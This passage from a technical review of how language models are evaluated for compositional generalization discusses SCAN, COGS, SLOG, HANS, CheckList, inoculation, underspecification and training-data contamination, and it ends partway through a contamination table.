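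$$1 - 2\,(0.45^{0.1} \cdot 0.05^{0.9} + 0.05^{0.1} \cdot 0.45^{0.9}) \approx 0.15$$

and for set B it is

$$1 - 2\,(0.5^{0.1} \cdot 0.05^{0.9}) \approx 0.87$$

Removing two compounds that made up only a tenth of set A is enough to produce that jump. The full method also includes larger combinations of rules and weights them to avoid counting overlapping ones twice.

Keysers and colleagues generated CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions, many about films, that the model must translate into database queries. They then searched for splits that maximised compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7 on both CFQ and SCAN. The table gives average accuracy on these splits and on random ones.

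| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

On CFQ splits with intermediate compound divergence, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. Keysers and colleagues concluded that compound divergence seems to capture the main difficulty these networks have with compositional generalization.

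Kim and Linzen object that a split chosen this way may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. The low scores show that the networks depend on familiar combinations, but not which missing combination caused each error. COGS does not control atom frequencies, but each of its test cases corresponds to a named gap in the training data.

### "The cake on the plate" as a subject

The hardest of these gaps to close is the one in the pizza test, where nouns with a prepositional phrase attached are objects in training and subjects in the test. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, list nine earlier systems, all of which scored 0% on this case. Petty and colleagues (2024) increased a Transformer's depth to up to 32 layers, and accuracy stayed near zero. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* nevertheless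 argues that Transformers can solve the task and that the problem is learning the solution. It bases this on RASP, a programming language designed to express what a Transformer can compute.

Wu and colleagues blame the output format. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is word 3 and the plate is word 6, so the modifier appears in the formula as `cake.nmod.on(x_3, x_6)`. In "The cake on the table burned", it must appear as `cake.nmod.on(x_1, x_4)` and come immediately after the list of nouns with "the". In training, a modifier never appears in that position and never involves a number as low as 1. Networks learn both regularities, although neither has anything to do with meaning. Wu and colleagues examined the errors of a network trained on the original data and found that it never put the modifier first.

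They then changed the training sentences to break these regularities. They moved the object to the front in 5% of the sentences with prepositional phrases, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". In a further experiment, they also scattered the filler word "um" through the sentences. In other experiments, they added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The table gives accuracy on modified subjects, averaged over 20 runs.

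| Change to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| objects moved to the front, filler words added | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| participial phrases with a label of their own | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| participial phrases with the same label as prepositional phrases | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The format affects lexical cases too. COGS writes each variable as three separate symbols, "x", "_" and a number. Deleting the first two doesn't change the meaning, but it raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62% to 81% on names that appear in training only as isolated words and in the test as objects. Wu and colleagues attribute this to frequency. After a comma, the training formulas continue with "x" 44,846 times and with the most common name, "Emma", only 4,279 times, so the network is less likely to write a name there.

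The revised dataset, ReCOGS, replaces word positions with random numbers and accepts any consistent renaming of the variables. It is harder than COGS overall, partly because the old numbering had also helped the networks track which word a variable stood for. On modified subjects, the Transformer now averaged 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%.

Moisio and colleagues accept that the format matters but doubt that it is the main cause. They point out that the largest gain, to 82.7%, came from giving participial phrases the same label as prepositional phrases. To the network, "painting" was then another preposition, and one that did occur in subjects, so the test had become lexical. They also tested an explanation for the smaller gain, to 24.7%. If participial phrases help because they put modifiers early in the sentence and the formula, adding them to subjects alone should help just as much. When they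 repeated the experiment, the Transformer scored 32.0% with participial phrases in subjects and objects but 0.2% with them in subjects alone.

Moisio and colleagues explain the difference by what a network can infer from its training data. If prepositional phrases appear only in objects and participial phrases only in subjects, little in the data indicates that the two are variants of one thing. If both appear in objects and one also appears in subjects, the network can more easily infer that the other can appear there too. They therefore propose that the deciding factor is *type diversity*, the number of different ways a phrase of the relevant type, here the noun phrase, is built in the training data. They tested this by adding one kind of variety after another.

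| Training data (each row includes the additions above it) | Accuracy on modified subjects (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| simple nouns, with prepositional phrases in objects only | 1.7% (±1.7) |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% (±4.3) |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8% (±8.5) |
| + adjectives | 26.0% (±13.7) |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% (±18.2) |
| + plurals | 69.3% (±12.7) |
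| + seven more verb tenses | 73.3% (±10.2) |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% (±1.9) |

The additions also make the dataset larger, so the first row is a control for size. It uses the original set padded with 60% more sentences, made by swapping words within existing structures, to match the size of the largest dataset. Accuracy without this padding was 2.1%, so size alone did not improve accuracy. The tenses are a second control because they add variety to verbs but not to noun phrases, and they made little difference.

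The result shows that the same network can fail or largely succeed on this case depending on its training data, even though those data never contain a prepositional phrase in a subject. It is less clear that the number of kinds causes the improvement. The two artificial structures, as in "the dog a2 a deck", have the same shape as "the dog on a deck", and their formulas differ from those of prepositional phrases only in the label. The last gain, above the 73% reached with the natural additions, may therefore come from how closely these phrases resemble the tested one.

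One finding that Jabbar and colleagues cite against structural tests also fits this account. The lexical test became harder when the test word no longer shared its contexts with similar words, so a network seems to need evidence of class membership for words as well as phrases. They also found that the structural test becomes easier when the training data contain modified subjects. This is consistent with both views, because the network then no longer has to infer that such subjects are possible.

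### Variety in SCAN, and the conflict with compound divergence

If variety is what matters, lexical generalization should fail when the training data contain few words of the same class as the tested word. Patel and colleagues (2022) had already found that Transformers come close to perfect accuracy on SCAN's "jump" split when the training data contain more verbs. The original data have only three verbs that follow the same pattern as "jump", whereas COGS has about 400 nouns that show how "hedgehog" should be used.

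Moisio and colleagues compared the two forms of generalization directly in 120 variants of SCAN. They varied the number of verbs, the number of verb-phrase patterns (such as "opposite", which turns twice in a given direction before acting), and the number of command patterns that repeat or reorder three verb phrases. The added items were invented words that behave like real ones. In each of the three groups, they limited one item to a single simple training example and tested the network on longer commands containing it. All variants used the same test set and training sets of nearly equal size.

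Accuracy on a group's held-out item rose from around 0% to 3% when the group had little variety to between 60% and 90% when it had much. The curve for the held-out verb, a lexical test, looked much like the curves for the two held-out patterns, which are structural tests. This is good evidence against the view that Transformers find structural generalization inherently harder than lexical generalization. But more variety sometimes lowered accuracy. With 90 added verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% as the number of verb-phrase patterns grew, probably because a training set of fixed size then has fewer examples of each pattern.

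These results conflict with the claim that higher compound divergence makes a test harder. In the SCAN variants, compound divergence and accuracy rose together, with average correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 for the three held-out items. The formula allows this because divergence grows when either the training set or the test set contains compounds that the other lacks. Compounds that appear only in the test set do make it harder, as with training set B above. But if questions with new verbs replace half of training set A, the compound divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.21 even though the model now has better evidence that one verb can take the place of another.

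Atom divergence also rises in this example, from 0 to about 0.15. Keysers and colleagues drew their main conclusion from a series of splits in which they kept it at 0.02 or below. The SCAN variants therefore don't refute Keysers and colleagues' findings under that condition, but they do refute the more general reading that a tester could tell how hard any split is by computing its divergence.

### Output symbols that the training data lack

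The other two structural cases in COGS involve nesting. The training set has clauses and prepositional phrases nested up to 2 deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and the test set has them nested 3 to 12 deep. Deeper sentences are longer, and COGS numbers its variables by word position. If the highest variable in training is number 47, a longer test sentence may require number 48. A person would write the next number, but these networks treat each number as an indivisible symbol, and the vector for 48 still has its random values from before training.

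In these two cases, the network has had no chance to learn a symbol that the answer requires. This is a separate kind of unfairness from the one in the 2019 definition, in which the data leave the right generalization open. Moisio and colleagues call the two cases practically impossible for such models and leave them out of their experiments.

Kim and Linzen had considered this explanation but thought it insufficient. Only 0.5% of the wrong outputs on nested sentences were correct apart from the numbers, and in 90.3% the network stopped too early. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a network that cannot produce the next symbol may well stop. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples, which exposed the networks to higher numbers and longer outputs without deeper nesting. Accuracy rose above the best published results. The networks could therefore handle deeper nesting,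 and the numbers, the length or both had held them back.

### Newer results on SLOG

COGS has only one structural case without this defect, which is little to base a conclusion on. Li and colleagues (2023) extended it to SLOG, which tests 17 kinds of structural generalization, many of them with relative clauses or questions. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compares published results with those of a new system, a small network on top of the pretrained language model BERT. The network assigns each word one of 24 grammatical categories, and a fixed procedure derives the formula from these categories.

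| System | All 17 kinds | Prepositional phrase in the subject | Clauses nested 5 to 12 deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained from scratch | 27.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| T5 (pretrained) | 40.6% | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA (pretrained) | 40.1% | 28.9% | 12.1% |
| AM-Parser (hand-written rules of combination) | 70.8% | 57.6% | 100.0% |
| Wei's system | 67.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Wei's system never has to write a variable number, and it handles deep nesting perfectly. This is consistent with the view that unseen variable numbers are a large part of the difficulty of deep nesting, although the system differs from the Transformer in many other ways. The system fails completely on modified subjects, which can't be due to the order or numbering of symbols in a formula. Wei attributes this failure to the training data, where modifiers occur only to the right of the verb.

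Wei also shows that an intermediate average score over a category can hide a sharp boundary between what a system can and cannot do. The system scores 41.4% on questions with modified nouns. The 1,000 test items fall into ten groups by grammatical structure, and the system gets every item right in six groups and every item wrong in the other four.

Wei's explanation of the failures on questions is less well supported. Wei assumes that the SLOG training data contain no questions or relative clauses, but Moisio and colleagues, who worked with the same dataset, cite training items such as "What did Emma eat?" and "Benjamin snapped a cookie that Michael served to Olivia". Their description is more plausible, because Wei's system uses special categories for questions and relative clauses, which it probably could not have learned from data that contained neither.

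When Moisio and colleagues added variety to SLOG's training data, the average accuracy of Transformers trained from scratch rose from 27.7% to 47.7% on the 13 kinds of generalization they tested. Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects rose from near zero to about 35%, but on relative clauses in subjects it reached only 1.8%. Lack of variety is thus one cause of failure among several, and the output format is another. In questions about a recipient, such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", networks wrote the question mark into the formula more than once in 63% of cases. Changing the order of terms in the formula reduced that to 18%. The scoring method also affects measured accuracy. T5 got 47.2% on one kind of question under exact string matching and 98.5% once the scorer ignored the order of terms and the names of variables.

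### From small networks to large language models

These experiments are useful because researchers can change the training data, retrain the model and repeat the same test. If accuracy on modified subjects then rises from 2% to 73% or more, the original data were a cause of the failure, and the failure is not evidence that Transformers cannot generalize in this way. Testing a single finished model could not establish this. However, adding a participial phrase changes word order, numbering and variety all at once, so the improvement alone does not show which change mattered. Moisio and colleagues needed a subjects-only experiment to separate these effects. They also used only one set of training settings per experiment, and many of their averages come from results that vary widely between seeds.

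Extending the results to large language models requires a further assumption, because the Transformers in these experiments had about one to ten million parameters and learned from a tiny fragment of English. Moisio and colleagues expect the gap between lexical and structural generalization to be insignificant for Transformers trained on real text, because English has many more kinds of noun phrase than their richest dataset. This conjecture is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and they don't claim that enough variety would bring Transformers to human level. Sun and colleagues (2023) found that the same models rank differently on different datasets for compositional generalization, so it is risky to infer from one dataset how a model will do elsewhere.

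The evidence from pretrained models is mixed. The models Jabbar and colleagues tested handled modified subjects easily, but T5, which was also pretrained on a great deal of English before training on COGS and SLOG, scored 0% and 0.8% on this case. Familiarity with the English phrase is evidently not always enough when the model must also write an unfamiliar kind of formula.

A compromise is to train on real text with one construction removed. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that related phrases, such as "the beautiful five days", help a model learn the removed construction. The method suits rare constructions, but subjects with prepositional phrases are so common that removing them would take out a large part of written English. The method also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained on much of the web.

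## Challenge suites for finished models

The SCAN and COGS experiments depended on retraining. A tester who receives a finished model usually cannot retrain it but can still choose the test items. A *challenge suite* is a set of items built to check one phenomenon or expose one suspected weakness. The main designs date from 2017 to 2020, and the scores published with them are for models that are now outdated. The designs, and the ways people can misread the results, also apply to newer models.

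### Building a suite: HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that a model for natural language inference might answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, regardless of order. This *lexical overlap* shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". It gives the same answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", but that answer is wrong.

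They had good reason to expect models to learn this shortcut. Among the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they counted 2,158 where it gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, making it right in 89% of the cases where it applies. Even the exceptions are weak evidence against it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

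The suite, called HANS, also covers two narrower shortcuts. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the shortcut and the correct rule disagree. They generated 1,000 items from each template by filling in nouns and verbs.

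A model could also fail such items because the words are unfamiliar, or pass them because one of the sentences is absurd. "The student read the book" doesn't entail "The book read the student", but a model could get that right just by detecting that the second sentence is implausible. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order. Some items also require knowing that a verb like "believe" can take a whole clause, as in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer". They thought it arguably unfair to expect this of a model whose training data only had "believe" with a noun as its object, so they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. This standard is looser than the formal definition of a fair test, but it serves the same purpose.

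Another five templates per shortcut produce control items, on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Without them, a model that answered "not entailment" to everything would get a perfect score. The complete suite has 30,000 items, half of them controls.

McCoy and colleagues then checked the labels with 200 crowd workers, excluding the 105 who got any of ten easy questions wrong. The other 95 labelled 76% of the HANS items correctly, and three linguists labelled 97% correctly. Crowd workers reach 92% on MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), which suggests that their mistakes did not come from the shortcuts.

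McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The last three columns of the table give accuracy on the items where each shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model | How it processes a sentence | MultiNLI | Control items | Any word order | Unbroken stretch | Phrase or clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | compares words, ignores their order | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | reads word by word | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
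| SPINN | follows a parse tree | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | pretrained Transformer | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT averages 55% over the whole suite, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The breakdown rules out guessing, because BERT's answers nearly always match those the shortcuts give, whether the shortcuts are right or wrong.

The controls also help interpret less clear-cut results, such as BERT's apparent partial knowledge of how "and" works. BERT correctly rejected 39% of the false conclusions in items like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". But it also wrongly rejected 23% of the true conclusions in the control items with "and", a difference of only 16 percentage points. It scored 0% on items that merely swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

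### Other designs

HANS tests for suspected shortcuts in a single task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a more general method adapted from software testing. The tester lists abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. A *minimum functionality test* consists of simple items with known answers. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the model's answer. A *directional test* changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction or not at all.

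*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from an existing test set instead. Experts make small edits to an item, usually to change the right answer, and the edited versions form a *contrast set* around the original. In 2017, by contrast, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had kept the right answer the same while adding a distractor sentence to passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset.

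| Design | Original item | Change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality test | "The food is not poor." | none | the model labels it positive or neutral |
| Invariance test | a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | the sentiment stays the same |
| Directional test | a tweet complaining about an airline's service | the tester adds "You are lame." | the sentiment does not become more positive |
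| Contrast set | the claim that pupils should wear uniforms, with the argument that uniforms emphasize social divisions | the claim becomes that schools should ban uniforms | the argument's label changes from "against" to "for" |
| Distractor sentence | a passage about quarterbacks, with the question who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII | the tester adds "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." | the answer is still John Elway |

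The item about uniforms shows what contrast sets are good at. A model that looks only at the argument, and never at the claim, must give the same label both times, so it gets one of the two wrong. Gardner and colleagues formalize the idea with a distance $d$ between inputs. A contrast set for an item $x$ is a sample from

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $y'$ is the right label for the edited input $x'$. In practice, experts judge what counts as a small edit. A model is *consistent* on the set if it gets every item in it right. This is a strict measure, since a model that had a 90% chance on each of four items, independently, would be consistent on only 66% of such sets. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and found that performance fell by up to 25% compared with the original test sets. They add that a contrast set, like other test sets, can expose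 a wrong boundary between labels but cannot confirm a right one.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to the sentiment analysis services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google's service got 54% of sentences like "The food is not poor" wrong. It changed its prediction for 21% of tweets when the testers changed a place name, and it rated 35% of tweets noticeably more positive after they added an insult. All three services misclassified at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

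They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of it, after training both on film reviews. BERT correctly labelled 91.5% of the test reviews that contained a negation but failed 85% of the sentences about the plane that wasn't awful. So a model can score well on natural examples that contain a negation even if it handles some simple negations badly, perhaps because other words in a review already reveal its sentiment.

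Some CheckList failures reflect an unfair test. BERT failed on 95% of plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed on 82%. Both models had been trained on film reviews labelled only positive or negative. The testers counted a prediction as neutral if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds, but nothing in the training data had taught the models to do that for neutral sentences.

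How many faults a suite reveals also depends on who writes it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with NLP experience two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing, while those who had CheckList's list of abilities and its templates found 6.2. Everyone tested the same model, so a short list of known faults may only mean that the testers had few ideas. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that the commercial services' success on sentences like "I am a black woman", which they always labelled neutral, shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they are fair to social groups.

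Invariance tests are easy to run on ordinary text because they don't require known correct answers. They also carry over easily to models that take instructions in natural language: if a user asks the same question in two ways, the answer should be the same. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of the trustworthiness of Transformers, cites work by Ferdaus and colleagues which found that large language models are highly sensitive to such variations and that static benchmarks are not enough to evaluate them. However, passing invariance tests doesn't show that a model's answers are right, since a model that gives the same answer to every input would pass them all.

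### Finding out why a model fails

A low score on a suite can mean that the model cannot learn the phenomenon or that its training data never required it to. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a model that does well on the original test set and badly on the challenge suite, train it further on a small number of challenge items, and retest it on held-out items from both. They distinguish three outcomes:

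1. The model now does well on both sets. The original training data probably had a gap, which a few examples were enough to fill.
2. Neither score changes. The suite has probably found a weakness of the model itself.
3. The score on the original test set falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one of them has artefacts that the other lacks, or a different mix of labels.

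Liu and colleagues tried this on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences and on five suites that Naik and colleagues made in 2018 by altering MultiNLI items. They used two inference models, ESIM and DA, and two reading comprehension models, none of which was a large pretrained model.

| Suite | How its items differ from the original data | Result of inoculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the hypothesis | 100 items close over 90% of ESIM's gap, original score holds | 1 |
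| Negation | "and false is not true" after the hypothesis | 100 items close over 90% of ESIM's gap, original score holds | 1 |
| Spelling errors | misspelt words | little change in either score | 2 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the premise | little change in either score | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | new items about quantities | 100 items close ESIM's whole gap, original score falls | 3 |
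| Distractor sentences | one misleading sentence after the passage | 400 items close over 60% of one model's gap, original score falls by 7% | 3 |

The numerical suite shows that a model can close the gap without acquiring the ability being tested. ESIM is very unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules score above 80% on the items. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those have the label "neutral". With the distractor items, the models probably learned that the last sentence of a passage is irrelevant. Jia and Liang had already seen models learn this from such items.

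In those two cases, the drop in the original score was a warning. A new shortcut that did no harm on the original data would produce no such drop, and the result would look like outcome 1. This could happen with the negation suite, because all its items end in the same meaningless phrase, "and false is not true". A model can recover its score by learning to ignore that phrase without handling negation any better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues claim only that the original training data had a gap that was easy to fill, and the evidence supports that. To show that the inoculated model handles negation better, a tester would have to retest it with different irrelevant clauses and with negations that do affect the answer.

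The second outcome is no safer to draw conclusions from. A model that doesn't improve after a few hundred examples might improve after many thousands or with other training settings. ESIM's initial gap on the length suite was only 2.5 points, which is too small to be strong evidence of a fundamental weakness. If nearly all of a suite's items have the same label, the third outcome will occur whatever the model's abilities, because the model learns to give that label.

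Pretrained models can also show the third outcome. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?*, a 2021 study of inference from tables, reports that a large RoBERTa model inoculated with 100 to 300 altered items improved on the harder altered items but got worse on the original test sets.

McCoy and colleagues had run a larger version of this experiment with HANS. They added 30,000 new items from the same templates to MultiNLI and retrained each model from scratch. BERT and ESIM then scored 100% on HANS, and their MultiNLI scores rose slightly. By the logic of inoculation, the models had originally failed because of a gap in the training data. Goldberg's 2019 finding that BERT does well on tasks that require it to tell subjects from objects independently supports this explanation for BERT. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the relevant knowledge of syntax but that training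 on MultiNLI had not taught it how to apply that knowledge to inference.

They also tested whether the models had only memorized the templates, by leaving some templates out of the added data and testing on those. The table gives BERT's accuracy on four kinds of item before and after this training. For each row, the added data contained many HANS items but none of the kind named in that row.

| Kind of item | Right answer | MultiNLI only | With other HANS items |
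|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | not entailment | 0% | 100% |
| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" → "The banker called the tourists" | not entailment | 18% | 84% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers" | not entailment | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" | entailment | 100% | 0% |

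The first two rows show real transfer, but the last shows a new shortcut. Before the extra training, BERT accepted all the valid conclusions from passive sentences. In the added data, passives appeared only with invalid conclusions, and after training on it BERT rejected the valid ones too, apparently because it had learned to associate passives with "not entailment". If McCoy and colleagues had tested only the kinds of items they trained on, they would have seen a perfect score.

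### Equal scores, different rules

The HANS results for BERT came from a single trained model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, starting each time from the same pretrained model. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, which served as an i.i.d. test. On average, two models gave the same label to 93% of the items. Their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS items where the lexical overlap shortcut fails, and from 0% to 66% on the items that swap subject and object. Whether BERT distinguished the doctor visiting the lawyer from the lawyer visiting the doctor thus depended partly on the random seed.

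The ordinary test may have missed this because so few MultiNLI pairs contradict the overlap shortcut. In the training set, only 261 of 392,702 pairs do, or 0.07%. If the proportion is the same in the development set, only six or seven of its 9,815 pairs contradict the shortcut. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, far less than the spread between the runs.

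The differences seem to reflect distinct solutions rather than noise around one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that dividing the 100 models by their scores on the overlap items gives essentially the same two groups as dividing them by where their parameters lie in the *loss landscape*, the map from a model's parameters to its training error. The models that generalize lie in one basin of low error, and the models that rely on the shortcut lie in another.

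D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the problem a general form. Developers choose a model $f$ so as to make its expected error on the training distribution $P$ small:

$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many models for which this quantity is about equally small. An i.i.d. test estimates the same quantity, so it cannot distinguish between them either, even if they behave very differently on other data.

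D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar explanation of shortcuts, in which a model without the shortcut would be less accurate on the training distribution. For instance, doctors may have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions in the training photographs. In such a case, every run should learn the shortcut. Large differences between runs with equal scores therefore show that the data neither require the shortcut nor rule it out.

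To measure the effect, they pretrained a large version of BERT five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy on MultiNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The rank correlation between that score and the HANS score was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27. A developer could therefore have learned almost nothing from the standard scores about which model did best on HANS. The correlation was similarly weak on most of Naik and colleagues' suites, although it reached about 0.4 for spelling errors. Scores on different suites also correlated weakly with one another, so a good score on one suite was little evidence of a good score on another.

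The differences extend to social bias. D'Amour and colleagues trained another 100 models to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, they then compared how similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all were about equally good at the task. A model could therefore do the task well without strong stereotypes.

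D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a challenge suite result applies to one trained model, not to an architecture or learning algorithm. This weakens many claims about what "BERT" or "Transformers" can do, including those based on the original HANS experiment. It matters less to someone evaluating only one finished model, because that model's parameters are fixed. But the result does not carry over if the developer retrains the model, even with the same data and code.

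### Training on the suite

Developers who learn that a model fails a suite will want to fix it, and the simplest way is to train on similar items. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses challenge sets this way to improve reading comprehension models. The passive sentences in HANS already showed one way this can go wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, studied this problem systematically with the CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and reading comprehension.

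They trained BERT models on part of each suite and tested them at increasing distances from it. The nearest test used new items for behaviours covered in training. The next left one behaviour at a time out of training, such as the negation of a positive statement, and a harder one left out a whole class of behaviours, such as all those involving negation. For each test, they took the harmonic mean of the share of suite items passed and the score on the ordinary test set, so that a model could not do well by sacrificing one for the other.

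Training on the suite generally raised scores on covered behaviours well above those of models that had never trained on it. The table gives the largest gain, in percentage points, that any of the training methods achieved on behaviours left out of training.

| Task | One behaviour left out | Whole class left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 18.4 | 12.8 |
| Duplicate questions | 6.9 | 2.2 |
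| Reading comprehension | 4.7 | 0.5 (not significant) |

These are the best results among 24 combinations of methods for each task, so typical gains were smaller. Training on a suite can evidently also improve behaviours the suite doesn't cover, at least in sentiment analysis, but the score on covered behaviours greatly overstates the improvement.

Some models learned to pass the tests without doing the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained one sentiment model only on invariance and directional tests, which a model can mostly pass by never changing its answer. It then labelled 95% of film reviews negative, when only 47% were, but labelled more than 99% of the suite's minimum functionality items not negative. Some reading comprehension models got nearly perfect scores on the minimum functionality tests but answered the invariance tests and the ordinary data with the first word of the passage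 or a full stop.

Models also had trouble with similar templates that have opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" ask the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. A model trained on only one of these types tended to give the other type the same label, and could do worse on it than a model trained on neither.

Mixing ordinary data into the suite training reduced the damage. A model trained on ordinary data and then on the suite alone averaged 67.5% on the ordinary test sets. When the second stage mixed both kinds of data, the average was 88.0%, only slightly lower than with no suite training. Luz de Araujo and Roth nevertheless say that their work is not a recommendation to train on behavioural tests.

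If a developer has trained a model on some items of a suite, the tester has to hold back whole kinds of behaviour, not just the remaining items. This is possible only if the tester knows what the developer used for training, and data drawn from much of the web may include a published suite without anyone intending it.

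## Tests for models trained on much of the web

SCAN and COGS tested networks whose training sentences were all known. Outsiders don't know the full training data of most commercial language models, which learn from a large part of the web and then from further data that the developer keeps private. A tester therefore cannot tell whether an item is new to such a model, so a right answer may come from memory. The 2019 definition of fairness also requires that the training data determine the right answer. The tester cannot check this either, so a wrong answer may come from a gap in the data.

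In the *wug test*, an old method from psychology, an experimenter shows a child an invented creature called a wug, then two of them, and waits for the child to say "wugs". The child has never heard that plural and must have formed it by a rule. Hupkes and colleagues point out that the same test works on a language model only if the invented word is missing from the training text, and nobody can be sure of that when the text is undisclosed. For the same reason, they say, it is hard to know whether the striking examples in developers' release papers show successful generalization.

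Researchers testing small networks usually worried that the training data were insufficient to determine the right answers. The web probably contains enough to answer most ordinary questions, so the main worry with web-trained models is that the test questions may also be in the training data. Some researchers therefore search open training data for test items, and others construct items that cannot be in the data. A third group argues that the distinction between old and new items no longer matters.

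### Searching an open corpus

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for *contamination*, the presence of test items or close variants. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical procedure. A program takes every run of eight words or word pieces from the test items and looks for the same runs in each training document. It gives rare runs more weight and deletes documents whose overlap score reaches 0.85. The developers found little contamination but acknowledge that the method misses paraphrased or translated items.

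In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much such methods miss by looking for *semantic duplicates*, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but contain everything needed to solve it. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 include a function that does the same job with different variable names and a different method.

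The researchers searched about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. They used a model to convert the text into vectors and, for each test item, picked out the 0.1% of texts whose vectors were most similar to the item's. A language model then judged up to 100 of these candidates per item from each dataset.

| Benchmark | Task | Duplicates found in Olmo 3's training data |
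|---|---|---|
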